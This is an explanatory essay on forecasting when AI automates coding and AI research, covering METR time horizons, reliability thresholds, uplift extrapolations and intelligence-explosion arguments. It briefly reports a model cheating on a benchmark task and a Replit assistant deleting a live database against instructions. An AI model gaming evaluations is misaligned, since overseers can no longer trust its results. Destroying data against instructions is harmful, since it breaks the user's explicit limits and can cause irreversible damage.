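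AI abilities are much less even than human ones. A person who runs out of time on a task will often finish if given more. Lifland guessed that an early 2025 AI that completed 40 percent of tasks at human speed and cost would reach only 45 to 50 percent with ten times as long. Many of the remaining tasks would be ones it could not do at all, and a company with no human coders would have nobody to give them to. For an AI like that, the required reliability might have to be 90 percent or more. Lifland settled on 80 percent because he expected a superhuman coder to be better at planning and at correcting its own mistakes, which would make its abilities more even, and partly because METR already published 80 percent horizons.

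The 80 percent figure is therefore a rough guide to how much of the work an AI can do, and has little to do with whether a company could tolerate one failed project in five. If an agent with an 80 percent success rate fails at random, a second attempt will usually fix the problem, but if it always fails on the same fifth of the tasks, the company still needs people for those. GPT-5's record near its 50% horizon looked more like repeated failure on the same tasks.

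Lifland and Jurkovic called the 80 percent "highly uncertain" but kept it fixed in their model, because a forecaster can express any change in reliability as a change in horizon. On GPT-5's curve, the 80 percent horizon is about 2.7 times as long as the 90 percent horizon, so requiring six months at 90 percent would be the same as requiring 16 months at 80 percent. That change is much smaller than the factor of 20 Lifland applied for METR's tasks and contractors. The step from 50 to 80 percent is larger than the step from 80 to 90. Jurkovic's month and a half at 80 percent corresponds to a 50 percent horizon of about eight work months, well beyond METR's one-month line.

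### One month and a list of gaps

Lifland gave considerably more weight to the AI 2027 forecast's second method. It requires a shorter horizon, then adds time for each difficulty that METR's tasks leave out. The first method accounted for all of these difficulties by requiring one very long horizon.

It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two, one because its scores depended too much on luck and the other because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They treated the other five as solved once an AI's average score reached 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person could score with eight hours on each. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6, and a curve through past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. Lifland guessed that an agent at this level would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours.

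The agent then has to reach an 80% horizon of about one month on software projects that come with clear instructions and ready-made tests. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a month as the low end for a difficult coding project and expected the horizon to grow to about six months while the AI overcame the other gaps. But the interval they entered into the model, 8 to 1,000 hours, has a median of about 90 hours, a little over two weeks of work.

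The table gives their median estimates for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

| Gap | What the AI has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | Changes to more than 20,000 lines, in files totaling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
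| Missing feedback | No ready-made tests and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

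The forecasters disagreed least about the time horizon. FutureSearch's estimate for it was the shortest of the three, but its estimates for the other gaps add up to about 62 months, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. These totals are rough because they are sums of medians. The FutureSearch forecasters thought that an AI might need to understand a million lines of code to make the necessary changes, and that developers might struggle to produce training data that complex.

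Missing feedback accounts for much of the difference. On RE-Bench, an agent can score its work at any time. The agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so 3.4 times. According to the FutureSearch forecasters, a substantial part of the agents' performance came from adjusting the starting settings and checking the score again, which is impossible when nothing produces a score. They also expected that an AI working without tests would have to understand what dozens of colleagues wanted, even as their goals changed.

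Jurkovic tried to estimate the gap from data. Letting an agent keep the best of several attempts, which also requires a score, raised its results as much as four to eight months of progress would. Jurkovic guessed that this was a third of the whole effect, and that an AI able to do very long projects would already have closed about half of the gap, which leaves 6 to 12 months. But Jurkovic's final median was three months, partly because training on tasks with clear scores might carry over well to tasks without them.

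Lifland also felt intuitively that an AI capable of long projects with tests should not find vaguer projects much harder. But progress on benchmarks had repeatedly surprised Lifland without having the real-world effects one might expect, and the interval for this gap runs from less than a month to almost four years.

Lifland's two methods agree only loosely. The gaps in Lifland's column, excluding the horizon itself and the cost and speed requirement, total 17.6 months. At the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic used, that is about four doublings, enough to lengthen a one-month horizon to about 15 months, whereas the first method required ten years. If doublings get faster, as Lifland thought quite possible, more of them would fit into the 17.6 months and the results would be closer. Even so, a forecaster who trusted Lifland's list of gaps could reasonably use a required horizon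 much shorter than ten years.

### The required horizon in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses the required horizon only to estimate when coding will be automated. The model measures AI progress in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. It extends METR's trend until the horizon reaches the length the forecaster has chosen, and takes the effective compute at that point as the amount needed for an automated coder. It then simulates how soon a company would reach that amount, given the growth of its computing power and staff and the help it gets from AI along the way.

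Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, first set the required 80% horizon at three years. In the first quarter of 2026 he cut it to one year, according to the AI Futures Project, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At a doubling time of four months, cutting the requirement by two thirds brings the date forward by a little over six months, perhaps a third of the change.

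METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, had already entered the forecast through the trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon, presumably because Claude was more useful at 12 hours than he had expected. That is legitimate but limited evidence about the threshold. What an agent can do with a 12-hour horizon reveals little about whether the last and hardest parts of a company's coding need a horizon of one year, three, or thirty.

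When the model came out, Kokotajlo said he was "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's trend, partly because he didn't know which threshold to use: "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" Those horizons are ten doublings apart, or almost three and a half years at his later doubling time.

He also worried that METR would have largely given up measuring by 2027, because the cost of building tasks and paying people to do them rises with task length. METR has kept going, and its new task set of November 2026 measures horizons of up to one work week. But the problem gets worse each time the horizon doubles. Timing one person on a ten-year task takes ten years, so a forecaster who adopts Lifland's threshold will have to guess how long such tasks take people in order to judge whether an AI has reached it.

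### Horizons longer than a career

There may also be a natural limit to how long a horizon can usefully get. A physicist commenting on the model on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that, to be superhuman, an AI only needs a longer horizon than one person could reach in a lifetime. A software engineer might work for 40 years, but only about ten of those would be uninterrupted coding. On this view, a requirement of 30 or 100 years has no meaning in human terms, because no person has ever done a coding task that long.

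The physicist was disputing an argument for expecting horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project holds that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Kokotajlo explained that such an AI would have no finite horizon if a horizon is the task length at which an employer's preference switches, with the AI better for much shorter tasks and a person better for much longer ones. A limit of ten years would not change this, because companies also give teams projects that take hundreds of work years, and an AI that replaces a whole coding staff has to do those projects too.

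However, METR defines an AI's horizon by the AI's own success rate, not by whether people would do better, as Lifland and Jurkovic noticed in April 2025. As long as that rate falls with task length, the horizon stays finite, however poorly people do. Suppose a company's engineers complete 40 percent of two-year projects within the planned time and an AI completes 70 percent. The AI's 80 percent horizon is then under two years, even though it does better than the engineers. If it also does better at every other length, it has no finite horizon by Kokotajlo's definition.

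The career-length objection therefore works well against forecasters who think coding will remain partly human until AI can do 100-year tasks. It is weaker against Lifland's ten years, which only happens to match the physicist's limit. Lifland thought companies needed an AI that could do six-month coding jobs on real tasks, and added the other nine and a half years to allow for METR's tidier tasks and slower people.

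### Replacing the horizon with coding uplift

In December 2025, Kokotajlo had already said he would prefer to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If researchers had run a good study of it every six months for several years, he wrote, forecasters could extend the trend to the date when AI made every engineer ten times as productive. He thought that by then AI would also be getting much better at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. He was more comfortable with that guess than with picking a time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also favors more direct measures such as uplift. Its author suspected that the time horizon is "too poorly defined" to show whether its growth is speeding up, and expected those measures to do better.

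Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made the change in August. They described the horizon method as serviceable but with "huge weaknesses", one being that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The simple version of their new method assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially. The waiting time is then

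months = D × log2((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where D is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift at which coding counts as automated. Kokotajlo's medians were a doubling time of 5 months, an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, and the date comes out as May 2028.

The choice of threshold affects this result much less than it affects a forecast based on horizons. The full AI Futures Model gives an uplift of 32 at the automated coder milestone, and using 32 instead of 20 adds only about four months. But the result depends heavily on how much AI speeds up engineers today, which is also hard to know. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, the bottom of a range from a METR study. METR thought the study underestimated the speedup because people who expected AI to help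 were less likely to take part. In a survey of Anthropic employees in April 2026, the average answer was 4. With the other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of 44 months and an uplift of 4 gives 13.

Most of the uncertainty is therefore now about the starting point rather than the threshold. That is still an improvement, because a better study could measure today's uplift, but none can measure the value of a ten-year horizon.

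The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the lower figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the higher is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the increase may come from surveying different people and summarizing their answers differently. Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of five months, which is longer than the surveys imply, partly in deference to colleagues who doubted that uplift was growing so fast.

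A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's August update raised a more basic problem. Uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, which doesn't show that AI could do the job without them, as an automated coder must. An uplift of 20 means that the engineers' own part of the work takes at most 5 percent of the time the whole job used to take. If only people can do that part, a company that fired its engineers would stop making progress. The full model includes a separate estimate of when AI can do every kind of coding task, which is meant to address this problem, but that estimate is based on how fast uplift is growing and an assumption about how difficulty varies among tasks.

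Lifland and colleagues also tried a third method, which extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level they associate with an automated coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as they acknowledged, they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift method before choosing his own numbers. Their overall medians for the automated coder still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, with Brendan Halstead's at January 2029.

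Within three months, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) considered these dates too late. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they responded to a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They shifted their focus from coding to the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete, and all of them now expected it in 2027. None of the simple extrapolations behind the new forecast starts from a time horizon.

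The forecast still bears on the required horizon, because a superhuman AI researcher is by definition also an automated coder. If GPT-6 Astra's success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, its 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of seven or eight hours. At the pace of the past 20 months, that would grow to about two work weeks by the end of 2027. So if the November forecast is right, either horizons are about to grow much faster than they have so far, or an AI will be able to replace a company's coders with an 80% horizon shorter than Jurkovic's month and a half and far shorter than the one year Kokotajlo required in April.

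## The view that success must be nearly certain

The thresholds described so far allow an agent to fail one task in two, or one in five. Critics reply that nobody can leave important work to such an agent unsupervised. They want success rates of 98 percent, 99.9 percent or higher. At those rates, even the best agents of late 2026 probably have horizons of minutes.

### What an unnoticed failure costs

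Thomas Kwa partly agrees. In a note for METR, Kwa warns that people can't delegate every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. In these tasks, failure has serious consequences and the result is hard to check.

Such a figure could come from weighing what successes save against what failures cost. Suppose nobody checks the agent's work, each success saves one dollar, and each failure costs c dollars. Delegating then breaks even at a success rate of c / (1 + c). An agent that succeeds half the time is worth using only if a failure costs less than a success saves. At 80 percent, a failure can cost up to four times as much as a success saves, and at 98 percent, up to 49 times as much. Many mistakes cost far more than that. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite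 instructions not to.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites that case as a reason to study how agents fail as well as how often. The group, which includes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One set required web browsing and file handling, and the other simulated airline customer service. The agents attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

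Accuracy rose greatly over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly, and on the web and file tasks it barely changed. One part of that score is consistency, which the researchers calculate for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. Consistency is 1 if all five attempts end the same way and falls toward 0 as the results approach an even split. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives averages between 0.55 and 0.87.

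An agent that fails every time scores well on this measure. The least accurate agent in the tracker, at 16.7 percent, has a consistency of 0.80, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85. So the study does not show what success rate a job needs. Its results on confidence are more relevant, because people could safely use an agent that failed one time in five if it flagged its own failures. The researchers scored how well each agent's stated confidence separated its successes from its failures, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75.

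In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI working alone where the stakes are high needs 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before unpredictable failures cease to matter. This range is their view, given without a calculation, and applies only to work that no person reviews. They don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They write that an agent with 90 percent accuracy may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own.

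Some evidence also suggests that agents rarely recover once they go wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came less than a fifth of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. But the sample excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the job, so the study can't show how often agents recover.

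### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the simplest model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps and failing any one step ruined the whole task. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

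If the failure rate per minute is r, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−rt)

At the 50% horizon this chance is one half, so r = ln(2) / T50. Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p and solving for the length gives

T_p = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon ten times shorter.

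The same conversion on METR's logistic curve is

T_p = T50 × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/b)

If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly is for GPT-5, b is 0.86 and the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon.

The table applies both formulas to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the November 2026 estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The last column uses the Weibull curve, which generalizes Ord's model by letting the failure rate rise or fall during the task.

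| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic, fivefold gap | Weibull, fivefold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 h | 40 h | 40 h |
| 80% | 12.9 h | 8 h | 8 h |
| 90% | 6.1 h | 3.1 h | 2.8 h |
| 98% | 70 min | 26 min | 16 min |
| 99% | 35 min | 12 min | 6 min |
| 99.9% | 3.5 min | 47 s | 13 s |

An agent that completes half of its week-long tasks may reach 99 percent success only on tasks that take a person between 6 and 35 minutes.

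The effect on a forecast is smaller, because horizons grow exponentially. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at 50% and 80%. If they do, and the doubling time stays at 3.8 months, the 99% horizon will reach 40 hours later than the 50% horizon by about 23 months on Ord's model and about 29 months on the logistic curve. Ord estimated a lag of four years, using the older doubling time of seven months.

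Rabanser and colleagues are pessimistic and expect each additional nine of reliability to be about as hard as the one before. Both curves roughly fit this expectation. Beyond 99 percent, each nine takes 3.3 doublings of the task horizon on Ord's model and 3.9 on the logistic curve. At the recent pace, that is 13 to 15 months per nine, so equally hard steps need not be slow. Showing that agents are off track would take further evidence, such as evidence that the curves break down at high success rates or that progress outside software is much slower.

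### Which curve the data favor

The assumption of a constant failure rate has lost support, including Ord's. Hamilton (2026) fitted the Weibull curve to METR's data. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for METR's human contractors. In February 2026 Ord accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the constant rate was probably wrong. Agents do better than a constant rate predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, which are the ones that matter for high reliability.

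The choice between the Weibull and logistic curves is still open. Hamilton found that each curve fitted seven of the models better than the other did, with the logistic slightly ahead overall. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested how well various curves predicted results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. The two again did about equally well, and the best was a logistic curve with the same steepness for all models.

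Curves that agree at middling success rates can still diverge at very high or low ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* found that even a constant-rate curve and a logistic one gave similar horizons on a set of mathematical programming problems. But Ord puts the Weibull horizon at 99% success at a twentieth of the logistic one. The table shows only a twofold difference because its two curves have the same 80% horizon. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible in advance, but thinks the main lesson is that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

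Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a value of k below 1 doesn't have to mean that agents become more dependable as they get further into a task. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is much higher for some kinds of task than for others. Among long tasks, the agent will succeed almost only on the easier kinds, so its overall success rate will fall more slowly with task length than a single constant failure rate would predict. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. This possibility doesn't affect the conversion from one horizon to another, which needs only the overall curve, but it means that METR's curve can't show whether agents are learning to correct their mistakes.

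Zhao also tested an assumption of Ord's chain of steps, that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, did chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next step. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A small model doing arithmetic may not be much like an agent writing software, but the result is a reason not to treat a week of work as five separate days.

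### The measured gap between 50 and 80 percent

The fivefold gap used above is typical of the 2025 measurements, which ranged from fourfold to sixfold. Even a fourfold gap is wider than the 3.1-fold gap that a constant failure rate would produce, which is a further reason to doubt that the failure rate is constant.

Claude Opus 4.6 appears to have a much wider gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. METR puts its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's reported adjustments for noise in the human times imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenfold gap. The gap is about eightfold without the publicly available tasks. Figures in Lewis (2026) (see *General capability*) imply a gap of about sixfold for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5.

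If GPT-6 Astra had a tenfold gap instead of a fivefold one, its 80% horizon would be 4 hours rather than 8 hours, and the logistic curve would put its 99% horizon at about 70 seconds rather than 12 minutes. The 99% estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the wider gap is real.

Much of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons probably comes from the way METR fits the curve. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, the curve predicts about 99.4% success on two-minute tasks and 99.9% on ten-second tasks. The extra failures make the whole fitted curve flatter, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80%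 one.

To show the size of this effect, Alexander Barry of METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell even though the changed record was strictly better, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit the two horizons separately. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but the task set is too small to support one. METR treated the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought" to check the main result.

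Errors in the human times also widen the gap. If METR lists an hour-long task as taking ten minutes, the agent's failures on it count against its record on short tasks. After Barry's rough correction for such errors, the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 are 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a sixfold gap. With one steepness for all models and no correction for errors, the gap is about fivefold. A gap of five or six therefore seems a better assumption for recent models than ten, but the meaning of an 80% horizon is also in dispute. In a reanalysis by Jonas Moss that Zhao describes, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to an average over all tasks of that length.

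### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR's tasks are too few and too imperfect to measure a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. An agent that fails one task in 100 on average has a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row, so an agent would need a perfect record on at least about 300 tasks to show that it is more than 99% reliable.

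METR's whole set had about 230 tasks in early 2026. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the original set that were one to four hours long, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. An agent with a success rate of 95 percent would still have a one in five chance of completing all 31. Hamilton estimates that telling the Weibull curve from the logistic at the highest success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

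If 2 percent of the tasks had broken instructions or scoring programs, no agent could score above 98 percent, and METR would estimate every agent's 99 percent horizon to be zero. The tasks also need to be varied, because a set of similar tasks could leave out the kind that an agent fails at in real use. A forecaster who requires 99 percent reliability therefore relies on the shape of a curve in a range where nobody has tested it.

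### Repeated attempts and imperfect checks

The main objection to this view is that a single attempt doesn't have to be reliable if someone can easily check the result and have the agent try again. Rabanser and colleagues themselves say that human review is why coding assistants are widely used even though they are far from dependable.

Take an agent with a success rate p on a task, and suppose that each attempt is independent and that a perfect checker rejects every wrong result. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

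1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 50% success rate, seven attempts give a 99.2% chance of at least one correct result. At 80%, three attempts give the same chance. If attempts are cheap to run, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would work almost like a 99% horizon of 40 hours.

Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts 95 percent of correct results and 10 percent of wrong ones, and the agent tries again until the checker accepts something. The odds that an accepted result is correct are

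p / (1 − p) × 0.95 / 0.10

An agent with a 50 percent success rate starts with even odds, so the odds that an accepted result is correct are 9.5 to 1, or about 90 percent. Further attempts can't raise that figure. To reach 99 percent with this agent, the checker would have to accept fewer than one in 100 wrong results. An agent with an 80 percent success rate would reach 97 percent with the original checker, so better agents don't need as strong a checker.

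Attempts are not independent either. According to Zhao, Fithian found that when METR's agents ran the same task several times, they either always succeeded or always failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites an estimate that the horizon at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row is only about 2.3 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If runs were independent and the 80% horizon were five times shorter than the 50% horizon, it would be about seven times shorter. Agents are thus more consistent on a given task than you would expect from their success rates. This helps a company that knows which tasks its agent can do, but it makes retries less useful.

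The table compares independent attempts with GPT-5's record near its 50% horizon, where it always solved about a third of the tasks and never solved another third. It allows up to seven attempts per task and assumes a 50% success rate on the remaining third.

| Attempts and checker | Correct result | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, perfect checker | 99% | 0% | 1% |
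| Independent attempts, erring checker | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5's pattern, perfect checker | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| GPT-5's pattern, erring checker | 63% | 21% | 16% |

In the last row, the agent can't do the task at all, so each retry only gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong result. After seven attempts, there is a 52 percent chance that it has done so. It would be safer to stop after two or three rejections and give the task to a person. The example also optimistically assumes that the checker's mistakes are random, but a checker with a blind spot could accept the same wrong result every time.

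So the retry argument works well when a test is close to perfect, as it can be for some software. It is much weaker when judging the work is nearly as hard as doing it, and Kwa thought 98 percent reliability might be necessary for those tasks.

### Human error and rare successes

Employers trust people with important work even though people sometimes fail. With Hamilton's k of 0.37 for humans, the 90-minute horizon of METR's contractors at 50% reliability would shrink to about four minutes at 80%, though that figure counts failures that may have had little to do with the tasks. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. At that rate, no person has a 99.9% horizon of any length. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and it uses checklists, second opinions and backup systems to reach a reliability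 it doesn't expect of any single pilot or mechanic.

Companies could put similar safeguards around agents, so requiring 99.9 percent reliability from the agent alone would hold it to a higher standard than the person it replaces. But these safeguards work partly because people often notice that they are stuck and ask for help. The Princeton agents' confidence was only weakly related to their results, which suggests that agents cannot yet do this dependably. Human contractors also did better on long tasks than Ord's first model predicted. They succeeded more than 20 percent of the time at 12 hours, whereas a constant failure rate would have given about 6 percent. Ord suggested that they might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but a mixture of stronger and weaker contractors could produce the same pattern.

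For some work, even a low success rate would be enough. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, for which progress may be "a long march through the nines", with scientific discovery, where any success rate above zero might be transformative. An agent with a 1 percent chance of solving an important problem has a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once in 300 independent attempts. Repeated attempts are worthwhile if they are inexpensive, failures do no harm, and a success is easy to recognize. Searching for a mathematical proof that a computer can check meets all three conditions, but experimental work often doesn't, because a mistaken finding can look like a discovery until someone repeats the experiment.

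## The view that the milestone is automated AI research

Many forecasters think the decisive point comes when AI can do all of AI research, not only the coding. Each improvement AI made to AI could then bring the next one sooner. A company that had automated only its coding would still depend on people to choose its experiments. Most thresholds for this milestone are based on how much research would slow down without people, or how fast AI is improving, rather than on task length.

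### How progress could feed on itself

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, sets out the argument in detail. Its milestone is AI that can replace any remote research worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. This is close to the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher, a system that makes all human AI researchers obsolete. Forethought's milestone is somewhat easier to reach, because the first systems to meet it could be slow and expensive, and might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought.

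Even so, automation would soon greatly increase research labor. The computing power used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. It estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that automated research might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

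Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so that the same computers can run two AI researchers. This first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months, and progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still.

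Forethought describes this with a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort doubles. It follows that

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4, each doubling takes 18 percent less time than the one before, and at 0.8 it takes 19 percent more. The evidence therefore suggests acceleration but doesn't rule out a slowdown. It is also indirect, because Epoch AI used the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort and measured the computing power needed to train AI, while the feedback loop depends on the computing power needed to run it.

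The milestone would still matter if r were below 1. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought also examines two major obstacles besides diminishing returns. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, and training each new model can take months. Forethought thinks more efficient algorithms could gradually reduce both obstacles.

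### Why automated coding may fall short

Suppose writing code takes up half of AI research. If AI did all of it instantly, research would go at most twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. More generally, if AI does a share f of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old pace, the speed-up is 1 / (1 − f). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at an expert workshop in July 2025 had several competing pictures of automation, including this one. Some expected AI to overcome each bottleneck in turn, while others expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do.

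Scarce computing power makes the limit tighter. Faster coding lets a company prepare more experiments than it can run, so its progress depends on research taste, the ability to pick the right ones. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on checkable software tasks, argues that using expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts amounts to having taste at least as good as theirs. In early 2026 he thought AI was at least several years from this at the current rate of progress. Taste was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. He thought this was because taste is harder to train by rewarding success.

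For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen drew a similar distinction between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A PhD student said that even experts with decades of experience struggle with this, and that AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data, whereas the most valuable ideas are exceptions.

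But a scientist at a leading AI company told the interviewers that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D". Greenblatt thinks this could be partly right because his understanding is that a lot of progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, which very fast engineers with mediocre taste could greatly speed up. People would supply the ideas, and AI might work alone on tasks that would take a person months. Whether a forecaster puts the milestone at coding or at research matters less if progress depends less on taste. The AI Futures Project found that its forecasters disagreed about the pace of events after the automated coder mainly because they made different assumptions about how fast AI's research taste improves.

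### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra defines milestones by what would happen to progress if people stopped contributing. Her essay *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, gives three tests that apply to any sector. Let T be the rate of progress with people and AI together, H the rate with people alone, and A the rate with AI alone.

| Milestone | Test | Condition | Cotra's expectation for AI research |
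|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI makes at least some progress without people | A > 0 | Within a couple of years, and possibly already |
| Parity | Losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people | A > H | A couple of years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | Progress would be faster without people | A > T | Within a year of parity |

No major sector has reached adequacy. Farms depend on machines, but if everyone stopped farming, nothing would be harvested. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to the best programs. Greenblatt reports that Cotra's median date for parity in AI research is early 2030.

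Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point where firing all the technical staff of the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25 percent, which means that A is more than 0.75 × T. She now describes this as somewhat beyond parity. How far beyond depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI doubles the pace, parity requires AI alone to sustain at least half of the doubled pace. If AI makes research 20 times as fast, parity requires AI alone to sustain only 5 percent of that pace, so a company could be past parity and still lose nearly all its speed by firing its researchers.

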